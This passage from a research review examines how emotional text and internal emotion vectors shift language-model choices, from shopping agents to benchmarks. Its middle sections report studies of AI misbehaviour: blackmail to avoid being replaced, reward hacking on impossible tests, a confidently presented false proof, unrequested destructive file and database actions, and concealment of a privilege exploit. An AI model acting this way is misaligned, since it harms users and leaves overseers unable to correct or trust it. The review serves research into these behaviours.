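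This is stronger evidence of spillover than the questionnaire scores. The agents were buying food instead of describing themselves, they weren't told to act anxious, and the neutral passages rule out added text alone as the cause.

### Why the effect looks so large

The usual measure of such an effect is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual results vary:

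d = (average without trauma story − average with trauma story) / standard deviation.

In the shopping experiment, effect sizes (d) ranged from 1.07 to 2.05 across conditions; by convention, 0.8 is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest effect (2.02), followed by Gemini 2.5 (1.56) and ChatGPT-5 (1.34).

These values are large partly because the baskets varied so little. A drop of 0.105 with a d of 1.6 implies a standard deviation of about 0.066. Repeated runs of one model with the same budget and catalog differ mainly because of randomness in text generation. Human shoppers also differ in taste, income and family size. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the same drop would give a d of about 0.5.

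SmarterArticles' comparison of the results with the much smaller effects common in psychology is misleading for the same reason. The absolute change is easier to interpret. If a basket's score were a simple average of its items' scores, a drop of 0.1 would be like replacing one item in ten, from the healthiest possible food to the least healthy. That is a modest change to one shopping trip, but a high d means the change is consistent, so an agent used by many people could shift most of their baskets in the same direction.

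### Questions with one right answer

Emotional text has much less effect on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" for fear, before questions from six benchmarks. These sentences express a user's feelings about the task, so they are not fully unrelated to it, but they don't change the right answer.

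The table shows percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For the last column, the researchers paraphrased each problem to include the emotion instead of adding a sentence before it.

| Model | No emotion | Fear | Anger | Happiness | Fear, problem paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.1 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 95.1 | 92.1 |
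| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 89.8 |

Across six emotions, the largest change from putting emotional text before a problem was a 1.8-point drop, with anger in GPT-OSS. Paraphrasing the problems to express an emotion lowered scores more, by 2 to 4 points with fear and up to 7.8 with surprise, though some paraphrases may have made the problems unclear.

On medical questions, changing "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" made little further difference, and human-written sentences had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, but not in a consistent direction, as the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

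Average accuracy can hide some changes. If an emotional sentence makes a model miss 3% of the questions it would have got right, but get right another 3% it would have missed, its score stays the same. To test whether such differences were predictable, Zhao, Yang and colleagues trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question. The model scored higher with the program's picks than it did, on average, with the same emotion for every question. That suggests the differences are not all noise, but a program choosing among six unemotional sentences might do just as well.

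Gozzi and Fallucchi (2025) reported a larger effect in *Bidirectional Emotional Influence in Human–LLM Interaction*. They tested five small open-weight models on tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The instructions expressed joy, anger, fear or apathy, with apathy as the neutral condition. The table shows each model's average score over seven tasks.

| Model | Apathy | Joy | Anger | Fear |
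|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.2 | 63.9 | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 54.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1 | 49.5 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.8 | 51.5 | 47.8 | 40.5 |
| Average | 56.4 | 58.1 | 56.0 | 53.6 |

Fear lowered the average by 2.8 points compared with apathy and 4.5 compared with joy. But two results from Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, account for about 70% of the 2.8-point drop. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72% to 21% on one task and from 19% to zero on a similar one.

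The first task has only two possible answers, so random guessing should score about 50%. A score of 21% suggests that the model often answered in a form that the automatic scoring didn't recognize. Formatting may also explain why Qwen's score at restoring missing names in a sentence rose from 1 under apathy to 37 under fear, since better reasoning is hard to accept as the explanation. The averages are therefore poor evidence that fear makes models reason worse.

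### Why open choices may be easier to change

One possible explanation is that emotional text gives some answers a small push, which matters only when the alternatives are close. Suppose an answer has probability p, and the text lowers its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], by 0.5. A probability of 99% falls to 98.4%, but a probability of 50% falls to 38%. A model that can solve a math problem usually gives the correct answer a probability close to 99%, while a model choosing between two kinds of bread is closer to 50% on each. A shopping basket contains many such choices, and the text may push them in the same direction.

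*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on another task that leaves room for judgment, advising people with risky plans in three areas of life. One person was a 29-year-old office worker who wanted to quit and write full time, with about 500 followers, $75 a month from writing and six months of savings. Five of the six models endorsed the plans more when the person expressed emotion, even though the facts were the same. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change. Conversation length did not explain the effect.

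Here the emotion is about the decision itself, so this isn't spillover from an unrelated event. The models may have been trying to comfort someone who wanted reassurance, but that didn't make the plan safer. Sometimes only the tone changes. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, chatbots advised patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. Gemini 3 Pro opened 85% of its replies with empathy when patients feared a rupture, but only 40% when they feared treatment. A good doctor might also open a conversation differently depending on what the patient fears.

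The experiments on open choices and those on questions with right answers differed in more than the type of task. The emotional sentences in the math tests had five to eight words, the trauma passages were much longer, and the experiments used different models. Ho and colleagues also found no reliable average effect of angry scenes on a card game, even though the models could choose freely among four decks. Giving the same models the same story before a math test and a shopping trip would show whether the type of task explains the difference.

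### Emotion or topic?

The stories changed the topic as well as the emotion, which could also explain the shopping result. Writing about disasters often mentions canned food, and writing about combat mentions packaged rations. These associations could lead a model to buy more processed food without any emotion being involved.

All five stories lowered the health score, even though a car accident has no obvious link to unhealthy food, and this is some evidence against this explanation. However, the size of the drop doesn't clearly follow anxiety either. The ambush story had the largest effect on the baskets, but it ranked third in how much it raised GPT-4's anxiety score, and the military story ranked first. This comparison is rough because it involves different models and assumes that both experiments used similar stories.

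An agent might also assume that the narrator is the customer. Comfort food could then be a reasonable guess about what someone wants after an assault, and the change would come from an inference about the customer rather than a bias.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that cues with little connection to emotion, such as prices, ratings and psychological nudges, substantially shift shopping agents' choices. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary of the work, which covers 17 agents and more than 80,000 experiments, people were far less sensitive to these cues. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* also found that weak cues that barely changed people's choices had larger effects on models. Agents may therefore overreact to a trauma story simply because they overreact to many kinds of cues.

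Researchers could separate emotion from topic by varying one and holding the other fixed:

| Text before shopping | Expected basket if emotion matters | Expected basket if topic matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dry insurance report about the car accident | Little change | Less healthy |
| Cheerful account of a military training exercise | No less healthy | Less healthy |
| Frightening story about a lost passport | Less healthy | Little change |

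Each text should be about as long as the original stories, and the prompt should specify that the narrator is not the customer. Human readers could check beforehand that the texts convey the intended emotions.

Relaxation exercises would be a poor test on their own. Mindfulness often appears alongside healthy eating in published text, so a healthier basket after a breathing exercise could again come from the topic rather than the calm. A calm passage about something unrelated to health, such as watching trains go by, would be a useful comparison.

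The existing baskets may already help explain the agents' choices. If agents bought canned food after the disaster story and ration-like food after the combat story, the stories' topics would better explain the choices. If they bought more sweets and snacks after every story, that would look more like human stress eating, though the agents might still be imitating stressed people or trying to comfort the customer.

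Repeating the experiment with a customer who asks for healthy food would also help. The MIT Media Lab found that agents treat stated preferences, such as a tight budget, almost as fixed rules. If the request removes the effect, the stories mainly influence choices the customer has left open. But if the baskets still become less healthy, the stories make the agent worse at following the customer's request.

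## What inside a model connects emotional context to its decisions?

In the shopping experiment, a trauma story at the start of a prompt changed what an agent bought later. Something in the model's internal activity must link the two, but the experiment recorded only the stories and purchases, so it can't show what the link is. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), which found emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that adding or subtracting them changed which activities the model preferred, how often it cheated on programming tasks and how often it resorted to blackmail. It is less clear whether the vectors represent emotions or the situations that usually cause them, such as running out of options.

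### How Anthropic built the vectors

Unlike Tak and colleagues, who used existing texts, Anthropic's researchers had the model write the texts itself:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud."
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories in which characters experience each emotion.
3. The researchers fed the stories back through the model, recorded its hidden states and averaged them for each emotion.
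4. From each average, they subtracted the mean across all the emotions.
5. They found the main ways in which hidden states vary on emotionally neutral text, and removed those components too.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short stories about people. If m<sub>e</sub> is the average hidden state for emotion e, this gives

v<sub>e</sub> = m<sub>e</sub> − (m<sub>1</sub> + … + m<sub>171</sub>)/171.

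The result may still contain unemotional differences, for example if angry stories have more dialogue than calm ones. Let u<sub>1</sub>, u<sub>2</sub> and so on be the main directions of variation in neutral text, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The final vector is

f<sub>e</sub> = v<sub>e</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> (v<sub>e</sub> · u<sub>i</sub>) u<sub>i</sub>.

As an invented example, suppose there are only three emotions and each hidden state has only three numbers. The average hidden state is (10, 4, 3) for fear, (10, −3, 1) for calm and (10, 2, 2) for pride. The mean of these is (10, 1, 2), and subtracting it from the fear average leaves (0, 3, 1). The 10 disappears because all the stories share it. If neutral texts differ mainly in the third number, the last step sets that number to zero, which makes the fear vector (0, 3, 0).

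The researchers can then measure how active an emotion is at any point in a text by calculating how far the hidden state extends along that emotion's vector. They can also use the vector to steer the model, as Tak and colleagues did.

The quality of the vectors depends on the stories. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a paper mainly about mathematical concepts, uses the same subtraction for 48 emotions but controls the texts more tightly. For each emotion, Llama 3.1 8B wrote three texts for every combination of five formats, such as a diary entry, and six settings, such as a hospital. The researchers dropped any text that named the emotion, which left at most 90 per emotion. These controls stop a fear vector from just representing the word "fear" or the topic of hospitals, but they can't separate fear from danger, because frightened characters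 are usually in danger whatever the setting.

### Evidence that the vectors track emotion

When Anthropic ran the vectors over a large collection of documents, each one was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion. A vector could do this just by detecting emotional words, so the researchers also used prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user says he has taken a certain dose of the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active, which shows that the model was responding to what the number meant. This isn't a bias, since a large overdose is a good reason for alarm.

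The vectors also form a pattern familiar from human psychology. In the full paper, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues identified the main axes along which the 171 vectors differ. Positions on the first axis correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (valence), and positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of how intense it is (arousal).

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found a similar valence axis in two open-weight models, so the pattern isn't specific to Claude. The highest correlations with valence were 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. The axis was clearest at layer 16 in Gemma and then faded, while in Apertus it built up gradually and stabilized around layer 20. A vector taken from the wrong layer could therefore be weak, which may partly explain why some experiments on small models found inconsistent effects.

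None of this shows that the vectors affect decisions. People write about joy and contentment in similar ways, and a model could learn those similarities without using them to make decisions.

### Why the vectors don't behave like a mood

Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is reading or about to write, rather than a mood that lasts for the rest of the conversation. When Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends.

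The emotion vectors also don't distinguish whose emotion they represent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners, the same vectors apply to the assistant, the user and fictional characters. For example, when the researchers asked Mythos Preview to choose between tasks by how helpful it could be, activity of the "desperate" vector had the strongest positive correlation (0.48) with its choices. This probably reflects the desperation of people who need help rather than a preference for being desperate.

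This makes the shopping result harder to explain. If the vectors return to normal after a story, it isn't obvious how the story could affect a basket filled later. A language model can draw on all the earlier text in its prompt each time it produces a word, so the story might reactivate an emotion vector while the agent compares products. The story's topic might also affect the choice without involving an emotion vector.

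Researchers could test this by measuring the vectors as the agent chooses each item, then subtracting any that the trauma story had made more active. If the baskets became healthy again, the emotion vectors would be a likely link. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind. Existing evidence shows that emotional text activates the vectors and that artificially changing the vectors alters decisions, but not that an unrelated story alters a later decision through them.

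### Steering preferences

To test whether emotion vectors affect preferences, Anthropic wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. The model tended to prefer activities that activated positive emotion vectors as it read them. Adding a positive vector while it read an option also made it prefer that option more.

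The researchers expressed preferences as Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. In the full paper, steering with one positive vector raised ratings by 212 points, and steering with one negative vector lowered them by 303. For a difference of D points, the expected chance of choosing the higher-rated option is

1/(1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

If the model originally chose two activities equally often, it would choose one of them 77% of the time after that activity gained 212 points, or 15% of the time if it instead lost 303 points. These are large changes, given that the activities themselves stayed the same.

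These effects differ somewhat from those of an incidental emotion, because the researchers added the vector while the model read a particular option and so may have made that option seem pleasant. A horror film shown before a choice between two lotteries doesn't link fear to either one. Adding the vector while the model reads an unrelated paragraph, and removing it before the options appear, would be closer to the human experiments.

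The link between pleasant emotions and preference also looks weaker in other Claude models. For the system card, Anthropic had four models, including Mythos Preview, choose between tasks. Preferred tasks consistently activated more intense emotions. Tasks' Elo ratings had correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 with arousal, but only −0.14 to 0.22 with valence, or pleasantness. In Mythos Preview, "awestruck" correlated most positively with preference and "indifferent" most negatively. Anthropic attributes this to the models often preferring tasks that involve hard problems or people in difficult circumstances, which are engaging without being pleasant.

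### Desperation and blackmail

In the blackmail experiment, the model faces a more serious decision. It plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can try to save itself by threatening to reveal the affair.

Anthropic first recorded the vectors without changing them. The "desperate" vector became active while the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It then tracked Alex's own position instead, and its activity rose sharply as the model reasoned that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. When the model went back to ordinary emails, the vector's activity returned to normal.

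Those readings could be a side effect of the decision, so the researchers also steered the model. Without steering, it chose blackmail in 22% of runs across similar scenarios. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), which applies similar methods to small models, gives the two main blackmail rates with steering.

| Change to the model | Effect on blackmail |
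|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% |
| Add "calm" | 0% |
| Subtract "nervous" | Increases |
| Add moderate "anger" | Increases |
| Add strong "anger" | The model exposes the affair to the whole company |

The 22% comes from an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. The released model rarely blackmails in these tests, so neither the 22% nor the 72% is an estimate of how often users would encounter this behavior.

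Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant emotions, but they apparently had opposite effects on blackmail. Adding desperation encouraged it, while nervousness seemed to hold the model back, since subtracting nervousness also encouraged blackmail. Subtracting calm produced some of the most extreme replies, including one in capital letters that presented blackmail and death as the only options.

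Moderate anger made the model blackmail more often, but with strong anger it revealed the affair to everyone and lost its leverage. A researcher who counted only blackmail might have concluded that strong anger made the model safer. Revealing the affair somewhat resembles the costly punishment in fairness games.

Other steering experiments show that a result at one strength may not hold at another. The system card describes a direction in Mythos Preview associated with unsafe and risky code. In some settings, steering moderately along such a direction made a forbidden action more likely, but steering harder made the model recognize the action as wrong and refuse. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering toward joy left a model's writing fluent, while steering toward anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Strong steering can therefore change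 a decision by changing the emotion, by triggering a refusal or by damaging the model's ability to write.

The blackmail result appears to meet the test for an emotional bias. The emails were the same in every condition, but adding the desperation vector raised the blackmail rate by 50 points. This conclusion depends on the vector adding only emotion. If it also makes the model treat its situation as more hopeless than the emails suggest, the model is also acting on false information.

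### Cheating without visible desperation

Anthropic found a similar effect on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test for a task without doing the task. The researchers gave the model programming problems with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One problem required a function that could sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. It then found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that worked for those lists but not for lists in general.

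Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Across a set of similar problems, adding this vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it.

Subtracting "calm" increased cheating about as much as adding "desperate" did, but their effects on the model's writing often differed. With less calm, the writing included outbursts in capitals, questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat, and celebration when the tests passed. Adding "desperate" sometimes led the model to cheat while its reasoning remained composed and methodical, with no visible sign of emotion.

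This limits what transcripts from the gambling experiments can show. They can show that a model is following an instruction to act afraid, but a lack of emotional language is much weaker evidence that emotion played no part. In Mythos Preview, too, emotion vectors matched expressed emotion only loosely. For the system card, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, then compared its emotion vectors with another model's ratings of the emotion expressed in its answers. The correlations were only 0.18 for calm and 0.46 for valence.

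In Mythos Preview, the "desperate" vector also rose during failed tasks, sometimes before reward hacking. In one case, a user asked the model to prove an unprovable algebraic inequality. The vector rose during the model's honest attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial version with some variables set to zero. The model went through 56 versions of this approach, and the vector rose again when the model briefly doubted that the approach would work. By the time the model confidently presented an incorrect proof, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors were rising.

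In another case, the model needed a tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, using increasingly strange workarounds. "Frustrated" peaked early, "desperate" built up more slowly, and "sorry" rose as the model drafted and redrafted an apology.

These two cases are less informative than the steering experiments because repeated failure could separately cause both the desperation reading and the search for a shortcut, and Anthropic didn't report steering the model in these episodes. The cases do show that the pattern found in Sonnet 4.5 also occurs in a more capable model during long tasks.

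### When relaxed models do more damage

One result in the system card suggests that models should not always be calm. Anthropic studied cases in which Mythos Preview, working as a programming agent, did something destructive without permission, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

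The researchers took real transcripts from use inside the company, cut them off just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there. They then steered it with three kinds of vectors:

| Vectors added | Stops to think first | Takes destructive action |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less often | More often |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More often | Less often |
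| Careful traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More often | Less often |

Transcripts without steering showed the same pattern. Positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think. All these results came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview in which the problem was more pronounced.

Anthropic found the result somewhat unexpected and suggests a parallel with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood. If so, positive emotion leads the model to act immediately, while negative emotion leads it to stop and consider the risk. This may also explain why calm reduced cheating in Sonnet 4.5. An agent about to delete files needs to think first, but an agent facing an impossible test has usually thought about it at length already, and more effort may only lead it to a shortcut.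 No experiment has tested both tasks in the same model with the same vectors, so the results could also differ because the models do.

The match with human emotion is only partial. Frustration is closer to anger than to fear, and Lerner and Keltner's theory predicts that anger makes people see less risk. In Mythos Preview, frustration was associated with more caution, as was paranoia. That fits the older valence theory, but the blackmail results don't, since desperation and nervousness, two negative emotions, had opposite effects.

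### Do the vectors represent emotions or situations?

Hiranya Peiris, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, thinks these inconsistencies may have a simpler explanation. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), she compares two hypotheses. Anthropic's is that the model has functional emotions, meaning that it behaves like a person under an emotion and that internal emotion concepts drive this behavior. The alternative is that the model represents features of its situation and does what usually follows in such a situation. These features include how many options it has left, whether anyone is watching and whether it can undo an action.

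Steering with emotion vectors would still change the model's behavior if the second hypothesis were true. Writers usually describe people who are running out of options as desperate, so the average hidden state for stories about desperation will also contain a representation of having few options. Suppose that only the "few options left" representation affects cheating, and that it has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "desperate" vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Adding 10 units of "desperate" would then also add 6 units of "few options left," and the model would cheat more. Steering with the emotion vector alone therefore can't show whether the representation of desperation causes the cheating or only overlaps with one that does.

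Peiris bases her case mainly on findings in the system card:

- **Traits and emotions had the same effect.** Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, but both made the model more careful. This makes sense if both put it in a situation that calls for caution.
- **Desperation fell when the model found any way forward.** It fell even when that way was a cheat, and the "satisfied" vector later rose for a proof that was wrong. Nothing had really been achieved, but the model's situation had changed from being stuck to having an answer to present.
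- **Steered desperation didn't always look desperate.** If the emotion were driving the cheating, Peiris argues, the writing should have shown it.
- **Unpleasant emotions seemed to have opposite effects.** They preceded reward hacking but reduced destructive actions. Situations can explain both, because being stuck and having a clear path lead to different behavior.

The incorrect proof is weaker evidence than it seems, because people's emotions follow their beliefs. A student who thinks she has finished a proof feels satisfied even if it contains an error. Cheating without visible emotion isn't decisive either, since Anthropic reported it only in some cases and people can also hide desperation while acting on it. It also isn't surprising that a trait and an emotion have the same effect, since a person might check her work out of anxiety or perfectionism.

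The last argument is stronger. If any emotion can encourage one kind of misbehavior and prevent another, the functional-emotions hypothesis makes few predictions until someone specifies which behaviors each emotion should encourage or prevent. Psychologists faced the same problem with fear and anger in humans. But the situational hypothesis is flexible too, because after seeing what a model did, one can nearly always describe a situation in which that behavior would be expected.

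The two hypotheses may also overlap. If emotions include appraisals, as Lerner and Keltner argue, a representation of "high stakes, few options, little control" could be part of an emotion. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions involve both interpreting situations and reorganizing processing across many systems in response. It objects that Anthropic's evidence, which is about categorizing situations and shaping outputs, covers only a fragment of this. By that standard, a direction that represents a shortage of options and increases cheating would fall well short of an emotion.

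The hypotheses predict cheating in response to different prompts. If desperation itself leads to cheating, a heartbreaking story about a lost child might make a programming agent cheat on its next task. If a shortage of options leads to cheating, that story should have little effect, but a cheerful message saying that five minutes remain and every other method has failed could make the agent cheat. Only the first effect would be an emotional bias in the sense used for people. The hypotheses also differ on whether monitoring emotion vectors would catch the most dangerous behavior.

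### Tests that could decide between them

Peiris proposes starting with two episodes in which early versions of Mythos Preview concealed what they had done. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, found a way to run code with extra privileges, and designed the code to disable itself afterward. In the other, a search accidentally revealed an answer the model was not supposed to see. The model submitted the answer but gave a wider margin of error than necessary so the result wouldn't look suspicious.

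Anthropic examined these episodes with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activity into features that each tend to respond to a recognizable topic. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in the first episode, and features for cheating were active in the second. Another tool, which translates internal activity into text, produced descriptions of growing excitement as the model devised the workaround, and then of a cleanup to avoid detection. The card gives no emotion-vector readings for either episode.

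Peiris suggests measuring the emotion vectors while the concealment features are active. If the vectors stayed flat, the representations that matter most for safety would lie outside them. She also expects the emotion readings to persist from the exploit into the cover-up if the vectors represent functional emotions, and to fade if they represent the situation.

That second prediction is doubtful because Anthropic found that the vectors activate only briefly, and functional emotions could also fade between the two phases. Flat readings would still matter because they would show that a model can deceive people without any activity that emotion vectors detect, much as some human wrongdoing is unemotional. But they wouldn't rule out a role for desperation in blackmail or reward hacking.

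Peiris also proposes comparing the concealment features with the emotion vectors, which needs only existing data. The system card reports this comparison for the feature for unsafe and risky code. The closest emotion vectors are "hateful," "disgusted" and "enraged," each with a cosine similarity of 0.13. That is probably more than chance, because two random directions in a space of 5,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.014. But it is still small, since any one of these vectors accounts for under 2% of the feature's squared length (0.13 squared is 0.017). Many weak overlaps can add up, so researchers would need to compare a concealment feature with all 171 emotion vectors together to find out how much of it they leave unexplained.

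Peiris also proposes looking at the order of events in failed tasks. If features related to reward hacking become active before desperation rises, or at the same time, she would treat desperation as a correlate instead of a cause. Timing alone can't settle this, because a model might think of a cheat, become more "desperate" and only then decide to use it, in which case desperation would still affect the decision.

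Her final test would apply both tools to simulated wars. She cites work by Kenneth Payne in which three leading models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises and never chose accommodation or withdrawal. If the models escalate because stories about crises with narrowing options usually end in escalation, steering them toward calm might change their tone but not their decisions.

A more direct test would separate desperation from a shortage of options before steering. Researchers could build a "few options left" vector from unemotional text, such as descriptions of chess endgames or travelers with one train connection left. They could then remove that component from the "desperate" vector, restore the vector to its original length, and repeat the reward-hacking experiment with each vector. If the remaining "desperate" vector still increased cheating, something about desperation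 beyond a shortage of options would matter. If only the "few options left" vector increased cheating, Peiris's explanation would be much stronger.

None of these tests seems to have a published result, and newer models haven't obviously changed what is known. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the card's model welfare assessment contained few surprises. The same section of the Mythos Preview card included much of its emotion research.

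The closest recent evidence comes from *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026), which studied how two much smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, judge whether a tweet is positive or negative. A simple classifier that used only eight emotion directions was right 89% and 91% of the time. Yet removing those directions from the models reduced accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing matched random ones. On a second set of texts, the extra losses were smaller and not statistically significant. The emotion directions contained nearly enough information for the task, but the models mostly didn't need them. If the same is true of larger models and harder decisions, an emotion vector could be one of several routes from an emotional text to a choice, and blocking it would not necessarily remove the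 bias.

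## Do these biases come from pretraining?

A model could acquire a human-like bias in at least three ways. In pretraining, it could learn the bias from the decisions of people and characters in the text, such as a frightened investor's decision to sell, or from textbooks and papers that describe the bias. It could also acquire the bias in post-training.

The most direct experiment on this question swapped post-training data between two models and found that the base model mattered more than the post-training data. But it didn't test emotional biases, and it couldn't identify which feature of pretraining was responsible.

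### Swapping the instruction data of two models

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studied instruction tuning, a step of post-training in which a model learns from example instructions paired with good answers. The study used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 contains conversations between users and an assistant, while Flan contains single questions with answers, drawn from more than 1,000 language tasks. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, and T5's developers had tuned it on Flan.

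Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on each dataset. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of 12 models. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from instruction data, while models that share a base should have similar biases if they come from pretraining.

Each model was tested for 32 cognitive biases. The tests for 30 of them came from an existing collection with 1,000 test cases per bias, mostly about decisions at work. Every case has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. One of the biases is anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. In the neutral version of one anchoring case, a manager is asked what share of her equipment she will allocate to a new protocol. In the other version, she is first asked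 whether she intends to allocate more than 74%.

The score for each bias runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that the trigger shifted the model's answers as it shifts people's, and a negative score means that it shifted them the other way. A model's 32 scores form its bias vector:

v = (v<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>2</sub>, …, v<sub>32</sub>).

The distance between two vectors shows how much two models differ in their biases overall. Itzhak and colleagues divided the models into two groups, once by base model and once by instruction data, and checked which division put similar models together. Their measures included the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to those in the other group, its score is

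s = (b − a)/max(a, b).

The average score is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when models are about as close to the other group as to their own.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

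Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. With scores for individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, both groupings beat chance, but the base model still mattered more (0.066 against 0.034). An algorithm that divided the models without information about their origins reproduced the grouping by base model with two exceptions.

These clusters are still weak. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases.

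The method also favored pretraining as the explanation, because lighter tuning leaves a model closer to its base. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. However, they found the same pattern in six fully tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT dataset. Light tuning can't explain that result, though six models is a small sample.

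There are also large differences between biases that the overall pattern does not show. The table shows the average scores for three biases, with the developers' original tuned models in the last two columns.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Original OLMo | Original Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
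| Status quo | −0.23 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.86 |

In the new models, framing depended on the base model, while loss aversion depended on the instruction data and appeared only with Tulu-2. The original models fit neither pattern. Flan-T5 had a stronger framing effect than OLMo, and neither was loss averse. Status quo bias varied so much between seeds (from −0.53 to 0.27 for OLMo with Tulu-2) that its averages mean little. The experiment therefore supports a claim about 32 biases as a group, but it is poor evidence of where any one of them comes from.

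### A hidden tendency, but not necessarily a human one

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates latent biases, which tuning then brings out. Before any tuning, five of the base models' six scores on three measures of bias were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the largest of the six was 0.09. The developers' tuned versions scored between −0.32 and 0.53 on the same measures.

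Models tuned on the same data ended up with different biases, so their base models must have differed in some relevant way that didn't show in their answers. One likely reason it didn't show is that the base models answered almost at random, which would hide any biased tendencies they had. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, OLMo scored 28.6% before tuning and T5 scored 23.0%.

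That hidden tendency doesn't necessarily come from human decisions. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as training text, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

The clustering test also detects only differences between models. If both models had learned the same loss aversion from human writing, their scores for it would be equally high and wouldn't help to tell them apart. Most models should share a bias they learned from people in general, so this test would miss it.

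Even a shared bias may not match human bias. People tend to value things more because they own them, which is called the endowment effect. All four combinations had negative average scores for this effect, the reverse of the human pattern. Qwen3-4B showed the same reversal with mugs and notebooks in experiments by Tak and colleagues.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues more broadly against treating models as mirrors of their training data. It notes that models' biases are often stronger than people's, and that some, such as a preference for text written by language models, probably have no source in the data.

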